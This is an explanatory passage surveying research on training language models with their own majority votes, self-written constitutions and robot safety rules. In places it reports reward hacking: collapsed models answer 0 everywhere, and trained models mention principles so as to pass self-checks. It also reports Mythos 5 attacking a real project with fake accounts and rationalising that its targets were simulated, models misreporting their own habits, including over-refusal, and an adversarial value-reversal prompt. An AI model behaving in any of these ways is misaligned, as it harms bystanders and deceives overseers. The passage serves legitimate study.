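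To choose auditors, Wang and colleagues used the known answers to half of the questions to measure how well each auditor corrected Qwen. They combined this with each auditor's distance from Qwen and its own resistance to the hints. The method picked GLM-5 for hints about the user's opinion and GPT-4o for the rest, assuming someone knew which kind of hint each question contained. On the remaining questions, 88.4% of the final answers were correct, compared with 82.4% when GPT-4o audited every question and 80.5% with no auditor. Without the results from the questions with known answers, the method picked Kimi every time, and accuracy fell to 66.0%.

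## Training a model on its own majority answer

Choosing a good auditor required questions with known answers, which many hard problems don't have. A majority-vote reward needs neither an auditor nor known answers. The model answers the same question many times, a program treats the most frequent answer as correct, and training makes that answer more likely. The rule mined from the model is that its most frequent answer is right. When that answer is wrong, training on it can make the model give it more often.

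Voting is a reasonable way to choose an answer. A maths problem usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. If a model is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers vary, the right answer will usually get the most votes.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, turned the vote into a training method. Each round works as follows:

1. The model answers each question in a small batch 32 times, writing out its reasoning.
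2. A program extracts the final answers and finds the most frequent one for each question.
3. Responses that end in this answer earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.
4. One training update makes the rewarded responses more likely and the others less likely.
5. The updated model starts again with the next batch.

The labels therefore come from a model that is changing. TTRL, a similar method that Zuo and colleagues developed at about the same time, trains on the test questions. This isn't cheating, because it never uses the correct answers.

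### One question, fifteen answers

Take a question on which a model gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. If it answers 15 times, the wrong answer wins the vote whenever it comes up at least eight times:

P(wrong answer wins) = Σ C(15, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 8 to 15

This comes to about 79%. Taking more samples makes the wrong answer win more often, because the vote then reflects the model's preference more reliably. With 64 samples, the wrong answer wins more than 90% of the time.

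In a typical vote, nine responses are wrong and six are right. The nine wrong ones earn 1 and the six right ones earn 0, so the average reward is 0.6. Training weights each response by its reward minus this average, which is +0.4 for each wrong response and −0.6 for each right one. The update makes the wrong answer more likely, and the next vote is then less likely to correct it:

| Probability of the wrong answer | Chance that it wins a vote of 15 |
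|---|---|
| 40% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 79% |
| 70% | 95% |
| 80% | 99.6% |

Early on, the right answer wins about one majority vote in five, and a lucky run of those wins could make it the model's more common answer. Once the model gives the wrong answer 80% of the time, the right one wins fewer than one vote in 200. If all 15 responses eventually agree, each gets the average reward, so the model learns nothing more from the question.

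The same arithmetic helps when the right answer starts at 60%, because training then pushes it towards 100%. A model trained this way can become much more accurate without learning any new mathematics, by giving its most common answer every time. But if training on one question didn't affect the answers to others, the model's accuracy could never rise much above that of its initial majority votes.

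### The case that the circle is fatal

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove a general version of this result. They assume a common form of training that maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the earlier model, where β sets the size of the penalty. If training fully optimised the model for one vote, the winning answer's probability p would become:

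p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, a wrong answer that the model gives 60% of the time would rise to 80% after one vote, 92% after two and 97% after three. A real update produces only part of each increase.

The theorem assumes that each question's vote always has the same winner and that every update makes that winner more likely. The winner's probability then approaches 100%, with the remaining gap shrinking by a roughly constant factor at each update. The final model answers every question with the winner of its first vote. It can still word its solutions in different ways, in the same proportions as before, but all of them lead to that answer. He et al. call this sharpening and extend the analysis to other rewards that a model derives from its own outputs, such as its confidence.

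The reported experiments support both assumptions. But the first, that the winner of a vote can never change, comes close to assuming the conclusion, because it implies that a wrong majority can never become right.

When researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model, on about 17,000 maths problems with a majority-vote reward, its accuracy on three sets of competition problems at first rose as fast as it did with true labels. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. The researchers tuned four training settings for each of five rewards derived from the model itself, and nearly every version eventually got worse. With the most stable settings they found, training still collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the problems.

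Shafayat and colleagues saw the same pattern with a larger model that had extra training in maths. At its best, their method roughly doubled the model's accuracy on unseen competition problems. On two of three training datasets, it did about as well as training with true labels. On the third, which was the hardest, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed just as the reward jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every question with 1 and some incoherent text.

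Training rewards the model for agreeing with its own majority answer, so a model that gives the same answer to every question earns the maximum reward.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on science problems with a majority-vote reward, and it learned to answer 0 to every problem. One problem asked how to prepare a sugar solution of a certain strength. In its reasoning, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sugar, but it gave 0 as its final answer. All its other attempts also ended in 0, so this answer matched the majority and earned the full reward.

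The theorem predicts that each question will settle on the answer that won its first vote, but 0 was surely not the model's first choice for the amount of sugar. The winners of many votes must have changed, which violates the theorem's first assumption. Something the model learned on some questions had affected its answers to others.

### When collapse doesn't happen

Training on a small set of problems seems to prevent the collapse. He et al. trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, with 600 steps per run. Accuracy held up with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the 32-problem and 512-problem runs on three random samples of each size and got the same results.

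Their explanation is that a model can memorise its answers to a few questions without changing much else. After 600 steps, the output probabilities of a model trained on 32 problems had moved only about half as far from the original model's as those of a model trained on 512. Shafayat and colleagues add that once the votes on a small set are unanimous, the model can gain no more reward. With a large set, the model keeps meeting new questions, and giving the same answer to all of them becomes an easy way to get more reward.

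Models also differ in how quickly they collapse. Under deliberately harsh settings, the seven models that He and colleagues tested took between 14 and 195 steps, and those that lasted longest also gained most from ordinary training with true labels. The test could therefore help choose a model with less computation, since it used less than a fifth as many tokens as the full training runs. He and colleagues define collapse as the point where the vote's rewards almost never match the true ones, so detecting it requires true labels, although they say the test needs none.

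### The case that wrong votes cancel

The worked example covered one question, but a model learns from many questions at once. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) base their argument in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* on this. Each training step in their experiments used 256 questions with 16 responses each. Every question contributes a gradient, a list of small proposed changes to the model's parameters. Training adds up the gradients and updates the parameters, which all questions share, once per step.

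A question's own gradient therefore has very little effect on the model's answer to it. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, it accounted for less than 1% of the change in that answer, and the gradients from the other questions accounted for the rest.

The first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base included 76 questions on which the vote was wrong but some responses were right. Wilson and colleagues calculated that the whole update would make a correct response more likely on 82% of these questions. On average, the questions' own wrong labels had almost no effect, while the other questions in the batch helped about as much as they would have with true labels.

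To measure the damage from wrong votes, they compared the update from majority votes, V, with the update that true labels would have produced from the same responses, T. They split V into a part along T and a part at right angles to it:

V = (1 − s)T + M

The shrinkage, s, is the fraction of the true update that is missing from the update the votes produce. The misdirection, m, is the length of M divided by the length of T. If the true update were a walk of 10 metres north, a shrinkage of 0.1 and a misdirection of 0.3 would make the walk end 9 metres north and 3 metres to the side.

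Shrinkage does little harm, because it works much like a slower learning rate. Misdirection moves the model somewhere that true labels would not have taken it. The cosine of the angle between the two updates combines both:

cos = (1 − s) / √((1 − s)² + m²)

A cosine of 1 means the updates point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and a negative value means the votes push the model away from the true direction. After 20 steps of training on votes, the shrinkage was 0.02 and the misdirection was 0.24, which gives a cosine of 0.97, or an angle of about 14 degrees.

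### Scattered errors and shared errors

The misdirection stays small because errors in unrelated directions mostly cancel. If 100 wrong labels each push the model one unit in an unrelated direction, the total push is only about 10 units, compared with 100 if they all push the same way.

Wilson and colleagues turn this into a formula. Let ε be the share of questions with wrong labels and B the number of questions in the batch. Let ρ be the average cosine between pairs of gradients, with ρ_e for the errors and ρ_g for the true gradients. If a wrong label's error is about as large as a typical true gradient, then:

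m² = ε × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

With 30% of labels wrong and ρ_g = 0.02, close to the value they measured for one model, the formula gives these misdirections:

| Questions in the batch | Scattered errors (ρ_e = 0) | Shared errors (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 2,560 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| 25,600 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

Bigger batches remove scattered errors but hardly reduce shared ones. The errors from real majority votes were scattered. In Qwen3-4B-Base before training, they were 30 to 60 times less aligned with each other than the true gradients were, and about as unrelated as gradients from purely random rewards.

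The researchers then tested five models from the Qwen and Llama families. Two updates from true labels differ if they use different questions, so the researchers used that difference as a baseline. For Qwen3-4B-Base, two true-label updates from separate halves of a batch had a cosine of 0.606. When one half used votes instead, the cosine was 0.600. After a correction for the limited number of questions, the updates from votes and from true labels pointed in the same direction on all five models, within the margin of error.

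A control experiment separated the number of errors from their pattern. The researchers took true rewards for the responses of a smaller Qwen model and reversed some of them. In one version they chose the responses at random. In the other they followed a rule, reversing the rewards of the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones. The table gives the corrected cosine with the true update (noise can push it slightly above 1):

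| Rewards reversed | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random errors shorten the expected update but don't change its direction. Reversing 20% of rewards at random reduces its length by 40%, because each reversed reward cancels a correct one. The length rule produces just as many errors, but they all favour short responses, so their effects add up. If the rule's error rate were 30%, training would move the model away from the right answers.

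The same measure detects milder biases. An ordinary learned reward model scored 0.98, measurably below 1, because it favours certain kinds of response on every question. This matches the earlier finding that a second judge helps little if its errors resemble the policy's.

The control only approximates voting, because it reversed rewards for individual responses, whereas a wrong vote mislabels a whole question. In a closer test, Rahman and colleagues replaced the true answers to some questions with the model's own most common wrong answer, then trained on the result. In most settings, performance barely suffered when up to 30% of the labels were wrong. Qwen models trained on maths and science tolerated 70%, but Llama models got worse at 50%. So the effects of even a model's most common mistakes can largely cancel out in training, though not for every model.

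### True labels still end ahead

Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions, once with majority votes and once with true labels. They tested both versions on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by taking 64 answers to each problem and marking the most frequent one. After 20 steps, the results were:

| Training | Majority answer correct |
|---|---|
| None | 74.7% |
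| Majority votes | 77.2% |
| True labels | 84.5% |

Single-answer accuracy rose by 23.7 points when the model was trained on votes and by 26.2 when it was trained on true labels. Training on votes thus achieved about 90% of the gain from true labels in single-answer accuracy, but only about a quarter of the gain in majority-answer accuracy. Much of what the model learned from votes was to repeat the answer it already gave most often, as the sharpening account predicts.

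But some of the improvement was new. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems. After training, it was right on 13 of those 66, or 20%, compared with the 7% expected from drawing new samples. The model had not trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on other questions.

The cosines don't explain why true labels worked better. Doubling the batch didn't clearly close the gap, although it should have reduced any misdirection within a step. The gap may arise because small errors persist from step to step. The errors at different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.40 for the true gradients. These errors were nearly unrelated, but after only nine steps their total had grown slightly more than it would have if they were fully unrelated.

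The training runs also lasted only 26 steps and used one model. Qwen models are known to improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so the vote may have contributed less to the improvement than it seems. The gradient comparison on five models is stronger evidence than the training results.

### How far the two accounts conflict

The two groups mostly studied different stages of training. Wilson and colleagues trained for 20 steps of 256 questions, or 5,120 questions in total. Shafayat and colleagues' model, trained on the hard collection, peaked after 400 to 600 steps of 16 questions, or 6,400 to 9,600 questions. The comparison is rough because the models and settings differed, but it suggests that Wilson and colleagues stopped at about the point where the decline began in the other study. Their results explain the rise but don't rule out a later decline.

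The main disagreement is whether a model can learn anything from its votes beyond what it already believes about each question. The evidence favours Wilson and colleagues, who argue that it can. The theorem holds each vote's winner fixed, but 13 wrong majorities became right. They also point out that TTRL raised one model's average accuracy above that of its original majority votes, which pure sharpening could not do.

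Some of the sharpening experiments support the same conclusion. He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong and trained the model on the votes. It became certain of its wrong answers, yet its accuracy on two sets of competition problems improved. In another test, they trained on 25 problems one at a time, with a reward for confidence instead of votes. The model's preferred answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more certain of the answer it already preferred. Because each batch contained only one problem, no others could outweigh a bad label.

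Shared errors may also explain the collapse better than sharpening does. As long as the model's mistakes differ from question to question, the general improvement outweighs them. If the model picks up a habit that raises agreement everywhere, such as answering 0, the push is the same on every question, so nothing cancels it and its effects add up, as those of the length rule did. This plausibly joins the two accounts, but Wilson and colleagues did not follow a run into collapse, so nobody can tell from their data whether the errors became aligned first.

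In the warehouse example, the miner lost the correct speed limit once the robot broke it often enough. In majority-vote training, the cause of the mistakes matters as well as their frequency. A model can be wrong on a third of the questions and still improve as long as its mistakes are unrelated, but a less frequent mistake can do more harm if it has the same cause every time. Wilson and colleagues expect true labels to matter most where a model holds a widespread misconception, or where training repeats the same questions until errors build up.

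### Interrupting the loop

A small set of problems with known answers can limit the damage. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the hard collection, about 170 problems, with their true answers. Testing the model on these during training shows when accuracy starts to fall, so the developer can keep the version from just before that. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every set of test problems, so almost any small labelled set would work.

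They also tried taking all the votes from the original model and never updating them. Training became stable and reached about the same accuracy. The fixed labels still include the original model's mistakes, but the model can no longer get a high reward by answering 1 to everything, because the labels don't change with it.

Labels based on the original model's votes seem to make training slower but safer. When Wilson and colleagues used those votes to relabel the responses of a partly trained model, the labels were nearly as accurate as those from current votes, at 33% correct against 35%. But they produced only 63% of the true update, compared with 98% for current votes.

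Another remedy was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which prevented collapse for at least three passes. This worked even when the researchers used the size of the majority to decide which problems were easy, so the method doesn't require knowing the correct answers. However, it excludes the problems from which the model has the most to learn.

### Votes that a computer has checked

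*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) adds outside information to the vote itself. For each response, a language model turns the reasoning into a short Python program, which a computer runs. If the program's output matches the response's final answer, that response gets extra votes. For one of the paper's models, counting such a response five times worked best.

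In the earlier example, nine responses were wrong and six were right. Suppose the programs confirm three of the right responses and one of the wrong ones. The right answer then wins by 18 votes (3 × 5 + 3) to 13 (5 + 8).

The researchers compared this with plain voting for five models on three sets of maths problems, and it did better in all 15 comparisons. These are the results for three of the models on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems:

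| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| Plain votes | 15.8% | 13.3% | 36.4% |
| Checked votes, programs by the same model | 16.7% | 16.9% | 39.8% |
| Checked votes, programs by a separate coding model | 20.8% | 17.1% | 40.0% |

The separate coding model solved only 1.7% of these maths problems by itself, so it can't have passed on much mathematical knowledge. When it judged the first model's responses without running any code, accuracy reached 18.3%. Running the programs added the other 2.5 points. A Python interpreter doesn't make the arithmetic mistakes that a language model does, so it is a useful outside check even when a model of the same kind writes the program.

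The gains on the easier sets were only one to three points, often within the variation between runs. The check was also right only about three times in four. Unconfirmed responses therefore kept one vote each, which worked better than throwing them out. The check is also likely to miss cases where a response misreads the problem, because the program follows the response's reasoning and may correctly calculate the answer to the wrong problem.

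Logic puzzles gave a much clearer result. Each puzzle has two characters, and each character is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. In one, A says "B is a knave" and B says "A and I are different," so A must be a knave and B a knight. A language model translated the puzzle into logical constraints, and a solver program checked which assignment fits them. The original model got 52.1% of the puzzles right. Plain majority voting reduced this to 48.6%, while voting with the solver's help raised it to 78.5%. Plain votes had reinforced the model's mistakes, and the solver added the standard of correctness they lacked.

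He and colleagues also argue for rewards based on checking an answer when checking is much easier than solving. They used a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model produced a solution and then, in a separate step, judged whether it was correct. Around step 200, the model began to exploit errors in its own judgements, but the judgements then became more accurate again, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. They class this as an external reward, which is a loose use of the term, since the same model gave the verdicts. However, the model was judging simple arithmetic that anyone can check, rather than how often it had given an answer.

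Outside information can also come before the loop starts. Rahman and colleagues found that majority voting did not help an ordinary Llama model with maths. They then trained the untuned version of that model on 43,500 worked solutions, keeping only those with correct final answers. This gave the model information from an answer key, although the voting still used none. After this training, majority voting did improve the model, and more so if it had also been trained on a large amount of mathematical text. Training on the same problems without the step-by-step reasoning did not have this effect.

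## Constitutions that a model writes for itself

A majority vote works only when answers can match exactly, as they can for maths problems. Two good replies to a worried parent may not share a single sentence. For open-ended requests like this, developers can write a list of principles that a good answer should follow, called a constitution, and have a language model judge answers against it.

Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the training method Constitutional AI in 2022 and chose the principles themselves. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) quotes one that favours whatever "a wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person would more likely say", and describes two phases of training. In the first, a model answers requests that invite harmful replies. A copy of the model criticises each answer using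 a randomly chosen principle, and the model rewrites the answer. After several such rounds, the developers train a new model on the rewritten answers. In the second phase, this new model writes pairs of answers, and a model (possibly the same one) picks the answer that better fits a random principle. These choices supply the reward for further training.

People therefore wrote the rules, but a model decided in each case whether an answer had followed them. Such a check can be circular if the model judges compliance or if it writes the rules. Suppose the warehouse owner gives the rule "drive at a safe speed near people" to the language model that steers the robot. If the model classifies 1.6 m/s as safe, the robot will pass people at that speed and the model will count this as following the rule. If the model also writes the rules, it may write "at most 1.6 m/s near people". That is just as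 bad for anyone the robot passes, but the owner can see the number and correct it.

### Principles from a model's own corrections

Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2025), in *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement*, had models write the principles as well. Their method, STaPLe, works like this:

1. The model answers a prompt. If the answer is already close to a reference answer from a public dataset, the program moves on.
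2. Otherwise the model sees its answer beside the reference and names a principle that would bring the two closer, such as "Clarity and Conciseness". It does this 16 times.
3. For each principle, the model criticises its first answer and rewrites it, now without seeing the reference.
4. The program keeps the rewrite closest to the reference, provided it is closer than the first answer was. If no rewrite is, it drops the prompt.
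5. Training teaches the model to follow its first answer with the chosen principle and the rewrite.

The trained model then repeats the process on new prompts. The researchers used 50,000 prompts in the first round and 10,000 in each of the next three. In one version, they also grouped similar principles and replaced each principle with the most central one in its group, which reduced thousands of principles to a constitution of a few dozen.

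The principles that Ramji and colleagues describe as mined from the model itself also depend on reference answers from elsewhere. The four datasets cover helpful and harmless conversation, general instructions, summaries and factual questions. Where a dataset contained pairs of answers, the preferred one became the reference. So each principle describes a difference between the model's answer and a reference that people, or in one dataset other AI systems, had helped to select. The method can therefore expose a systematic flaw. If a model rambles in every answer and the references don't, "conciseness" will come up repeatedly.

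What counts as close matters a great deal, though. The program used a score called Rouge-L, which compares the words of two texts:

F = 2L / (m + n)

Here m and n are the lengths of the texts in words, and L is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both, with gaps allowed. Suppose the reference has 50 words and the model's answer has 120, of which 30 match. The score is 60/170, or 0.35, which is below the study's cutoff of 0.4, so the model tries again. If it deletes 60 words that match nothing, the score rises to 60/110, or 0.55, even though the answer has gained no correct content. It may well be easier to read, however. Some serious errors also barely lower the score, so "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" score 0.89 when compared with each other.

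Some of the principles look like products of this measure. In the constitutions that a Llama model and IBM's Granite model wrote, the most common principles concern conciseness and empathy. Ramji and colleagues attribute Granite's emphasis on these to the summaries and the harmlessness conversations in the data. But Llama's list also includes a principle favoring "a plausible yet incomplete answer or an educated guess" when direct information is missing. In a chatbot, that is close to an instruction to make things up. It could have arisen because a wrong guess often shares more words with the reference than "I don't know" does. The same list includes "Transparency and Honesty", so a person reading it would have reason to ask which principle should take priority. This example supports Ramji and colleagues' view that there is value in having people review the principles in every round.

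### Who judged the improvement

The main results come from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to everyday requests. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each of three small models won:

| Training | Llama | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9 | 30.2 | 30.4 |
| On the reference answers | 26.4 | 30.1 | 30.0 |
| On the best rewrites without principles, four rounds | 31.8 | 35.6 | 37.8 |
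| STaPLe, one round | 32.2 | 36.7 | 37.3 |
| STaPLe, three rounds | 35.6 | 39.8 | 39.8 |
| STaPLe, four rounds | 33.4 | 38.4 | 40.2 |

Training directly on the reference answers didn't help. The references helped when the model saw them while naming principles and the program used them to choose among the model's rewrites. Naming the principle added another 1.6 to 2.8 points by the fourth round. The version with a shorter, more readable list of principles did about as well. In the fourth round, Llama and Granite got worse, while Qwen still improved slightly.

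In a further test, a judge model called Prometheus compared each trained model's answers with those of the untrained version and picked the answer that better showed the principle the trained model had named. If the model named "Directness", the more direct answer won. After four rounds, the trained models won between 68% and 73% of the comparisons. This result is harder to interpret because the trained models chose the criterion they were judged on, so a model that always named directness and became curt would do very well. The result shows that the models followed the principles they named, but not that their answers were better.

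Language models judged all of these results. Some judges favour their own answers, and judges can share other biases, so a comparison by people would have been much more convincing.

### Rules for robots from imagined accidents

Sometimes there are no reference answers to learn from, because nobody wants to collect examples of robots hurting people. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) used models to generate imaginary accidents instead. For ordinary video frames of homes and offices, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on a table, and an image generator added it to the picture. Gemini then generated situations based on the new picture, good and bad instructions for a robot in each situation, and rules that would prevent the bad ones. One rule forbids pointing a running chainsaw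 at any living being.

This produces far more rules than anyone can use, and many repeat each other. A merging program adds a rule to the constitution only if the constitution doesn't already cover it and the rule creates no ethical conflict. Another program then amends the rules. It prompts a language model for a case where a rule fails, has the model write an amendment for that case, and repeats this up to ten times. For instance, the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, which would seem to rule out surgery. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

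To test a constitution, the researchers gave Gemini a situation and an instruction, asked whether the instruction violated the constitution, and compared the verdict with people's views on whether the instruction was undesirable. They ran the test in two versions. In the adversarial version, the prompt told Gemini that its sense of good and bad was reversed but that it must still follow its constitution. The table shows how often Gemini agreed with people under some of the 339 constitutions in the comparison:

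| Constitution | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| One line, titled "You Decide" | 76.1% | 29.9% | 53.0% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Nine principles from Anthropic | 86.4% | 69.8% | 78.1% |
| Two lines by a researcher, titled "Good Person", amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
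| The same number of generated rules, amended ten times | 85.7% | 76.9% | 81.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

A generated constitution had the best average, 84.3%, but this isn't directly comparable with the 58.6% for no constitution because Gemini was asked different questions. Without a constitution there is nothing to violate, so the researchers asked Gemini whether the instruction was undesirable. The adversarial prompt tells it to reverse exactly that judgement, so a model that obeys the prompt should get most of those answers wrong. Sermanet and colleagues say that the baseline is at a disadvantage. In the normal version the gap is only about four points, and the questions still differ.

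In a fairer comparison, between one constitution and another, the best generated rules beat Anthropic's nine principles by 6.2 points on average. The lead was only 1.3 points in the normal version, where the two lines about a good person did better than either. Picking the best of 339 entries on one test also slightly inflates its score. So the advantage of the long constitution is mainly that it still works when the model reading it has bad judgement. This makes sense, because a model with a reversed idea of a good person gets no help from a rule to act like one, but it would understand "do not leave the fenced area" much as any other model would.

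A drawback of the amended constitution is its length. Its 128 rules run to almost 298,000 characters, more than 2,300 per rule. Sermanet and colleagues say that people should carefully review a constitution before using it, but also that this one is very long for people to read. An unamended set of 128 rules drawn from science fiction scenarios scored 81.7% with about 17,000 characters, and most owners would probably prefer a document short enough to read in full. Amendment can also lower the score. Ten rounds of it reduced the average for Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%.

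Gemini came up with the dangers, wrote the rules and applied them, so a hazard that it doesn't recognise could get past all three steps. Results on questions based on injury reports from American hospitals are mildly reassuring, because the reports record real accidents, whether or not Gemini can recognise the hazards involved. Gemini's answers matched people's 94.7% of the time using a short constitution generated from images, compared with 87.6% using Asimov's laws. When GPT-4 Turbo, a model from another company, applied the same two constitutions, the figures were 93.2% and 92.0%. However, the set has only 319 instructions, and Gemini wrote the questions from the reports.

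A model can misapply a sensible rule. In a live demonstration, the researchers pointed a camera at a table and asked the model whether instructions were allowed. It correctly refused to use a knife on a hand, but it also refused to cut a banana because it classified the banana as fragile.

### One rule, several readings

Lawyers have dealt for centuries with rules that can justify opposite decisions, and He, Nadeem and colleagues borrow from them. In their opening example, GPT-4 controls an elevator under Asimov's laws. Earlier passengers have mentioned a deadly virus and a strict lockdown, and now a couple who seem unaware of this want to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the elevator to keep them safe. When told later that some time had passed, it let them out because keeping them there might now do more harm than good. The laws hadn't changed, and the ban on letting humans come to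 harm could justify either decision.

A rule such as "minimize harm" could mean only physical harm, or it could also include emotional harm and damage to reputation. If a user asks for an opinion on a novel and the model bluntly calls it dull, the answer obeys the rule on the narrow reading but breaks it on the broad one. A model that judges its own answers can pick either reading, and may pick a different one next time.

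He, Nadeem and colleagues turned 56 principles from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into standalone rules. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged whether the answers in real conversations obeyed them. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one about equality and one about desiring only humanity's benefit, at least one judge disagreed in more than 85%.

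Five judges would fail to be unanimous about half the time if each independently departed from the usual verdict just 13% of the time, so the figure of one half is less dramatic than it sounds. The 85% for those two rules is more serious. Judges who tossed coins would fail to agree in 94% of cases, so the wording of the two rules did very little to determine the verdicts. These figures may not carry over directly to Constitutional AI, which involves choosing which of two answers fits a principle better. That is often easier than deciding whether a single answer complies.

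The judges mostly read the rules broadly. Broad readings dominated for a rule about minimising existential risks to humanity, but most judges read a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism more narrowly. A shared tendency is probably worse for training than random disagreement. Unrelated errors largely cancelled out in the majority-vote experiments, but a model that always reads "harm" as physical harm will mislabel every insult in the same way.

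He, Nadeem and colleagues tried two remedies from legal practice. One tells every judge which method of interpretation to use, as courts do when they follow established canons. The other has a model rewrite the rule until judges using different methods agree, as a government agency clarifies a vague law. Both made the verdicts more consistent, although for the rule about humanity's benefit only a few of the twelve methods helped. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. For example, a rewrite that limits "harm" to physical injury would end the argument about the novel by permitting every insult. Somebody who knows what the rule was for has to check the new wording.

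### A model that checks itself against people's rules

A model can still read a rule well enough to catch many of its own mistakes. In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote two constitutions with deliberately unusual principles, such as including a historical parallel from a non-Western context. A model answered a request with the principles in view, then rated its answer from 1 to 5 on each principle. If any rating fell below 3, it criticised the answer and rewrote it.

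The share of ratings that showed a violation fell for all three models under both constitutions. The largest drop was from 47.3% to 13.3%, for Claude Haiku 3.5, and the smallest was from 4.0% to 2.9%, for a Mistral model. GPT-4.1 judged the final answers and agreed with people about whether an answer violated a principle in 81% to 89% of cases, about as often as people agreed with each other. So a model can break a rule while writing and recognise the violation when it reviews the answer. The principles came from people, which helped, and some are easy to check, such as whether an answer contains a historical parallel.

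The researchers then trained a model on its own rewritten answers. When it answered without seeing the principles, its average score rose from 1.68 to 4.60 out of 5. But when trained models went through the self-check again, their final answers could be worse than those of an ordinary model that went through it. Bell and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the trained models had learned to mention the principles by name, which made poor answers seem compliant in the self-check. If they are right, training a model on answers that pass a check can teach it to pass without doing what the check was meant to ensure.

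### When a model's statements condemn its conduct

Rules that a model writes for itself don't have to repeat its flaws, because a model can state a rule that it breaks. People have written a great deal about why lying and stealing are wrong, and a model that learned from this writing can reproduce it however the model itself behaves. In the warehouse, a miner that watches the robot can only learn how fast the robot drives, but a language model might give the right speed limit if asked.

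A recent incident shows how far a model's actions can depart from its stated judgments. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) recounts that in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The institute's researchers then replayed the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for models from other developers.

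A rule against harming real people, applied with the model's own answer to the direct question, would have condemned those attacks. But a model applying the rule during the task could conclude that it hadn't broken it, because Mythos 5 often reasoned mid-task that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It is better to ask the question outside the task. This fits the earlier finding that Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of documents as very risky in a new conversation but harmless just after leaking them itself.

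Models cannot be relied on to describe their own faults accurately. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) asked 25 models 300 questions about their habits, such as refusing harmless requests or adding needless disclaimers, and repeated each question 30 times. The answers were very stable and fell into five groups. The study then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary requests. Three language models rated all of these responses for the same habits, and 151 people rated 300 of them.

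| Habit | Self-description and human ratings | Self-description and model ratings | Human and model ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

On average, the models' descriptions of themselves had a correlation of only 0.09 with how people rated them, where 1 means that two measures rank the models in the same order and 0 means that they are unrelated. Guardedness is the clearest case, because people and language models largely agreed about which models were guarded, but the self-descriptions didn't match the ratings from either group. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it as far more guarded.

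Models' self-descriptions of responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, matched language-model judges' ratings much better than people's ratings. Responsiveness was also the only habit on which the correlation between self-descriptions and the judges' ratings was clearly different from zero. A developer who checked the self-descriptions only against those judges would have found good support for them on this habit. But this is one habit of five, measured on 25 models, and Contreras calls the result suggestive. There is stronger evidence that self-descriptions are only weakly linked to behaviour.

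The study tested only self-descriptions such as "I tend to be cautious", whereas a constitution consists of prescriptions such as "one should be cautious". Still, the result is a reason against building a constitution by asking a model where it goes wrong. A model that fails to identify its own excessive refusals has no basis for writing a rule against them, so someone has to examine its answers to find that flaw.

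### Leaving the writing to people

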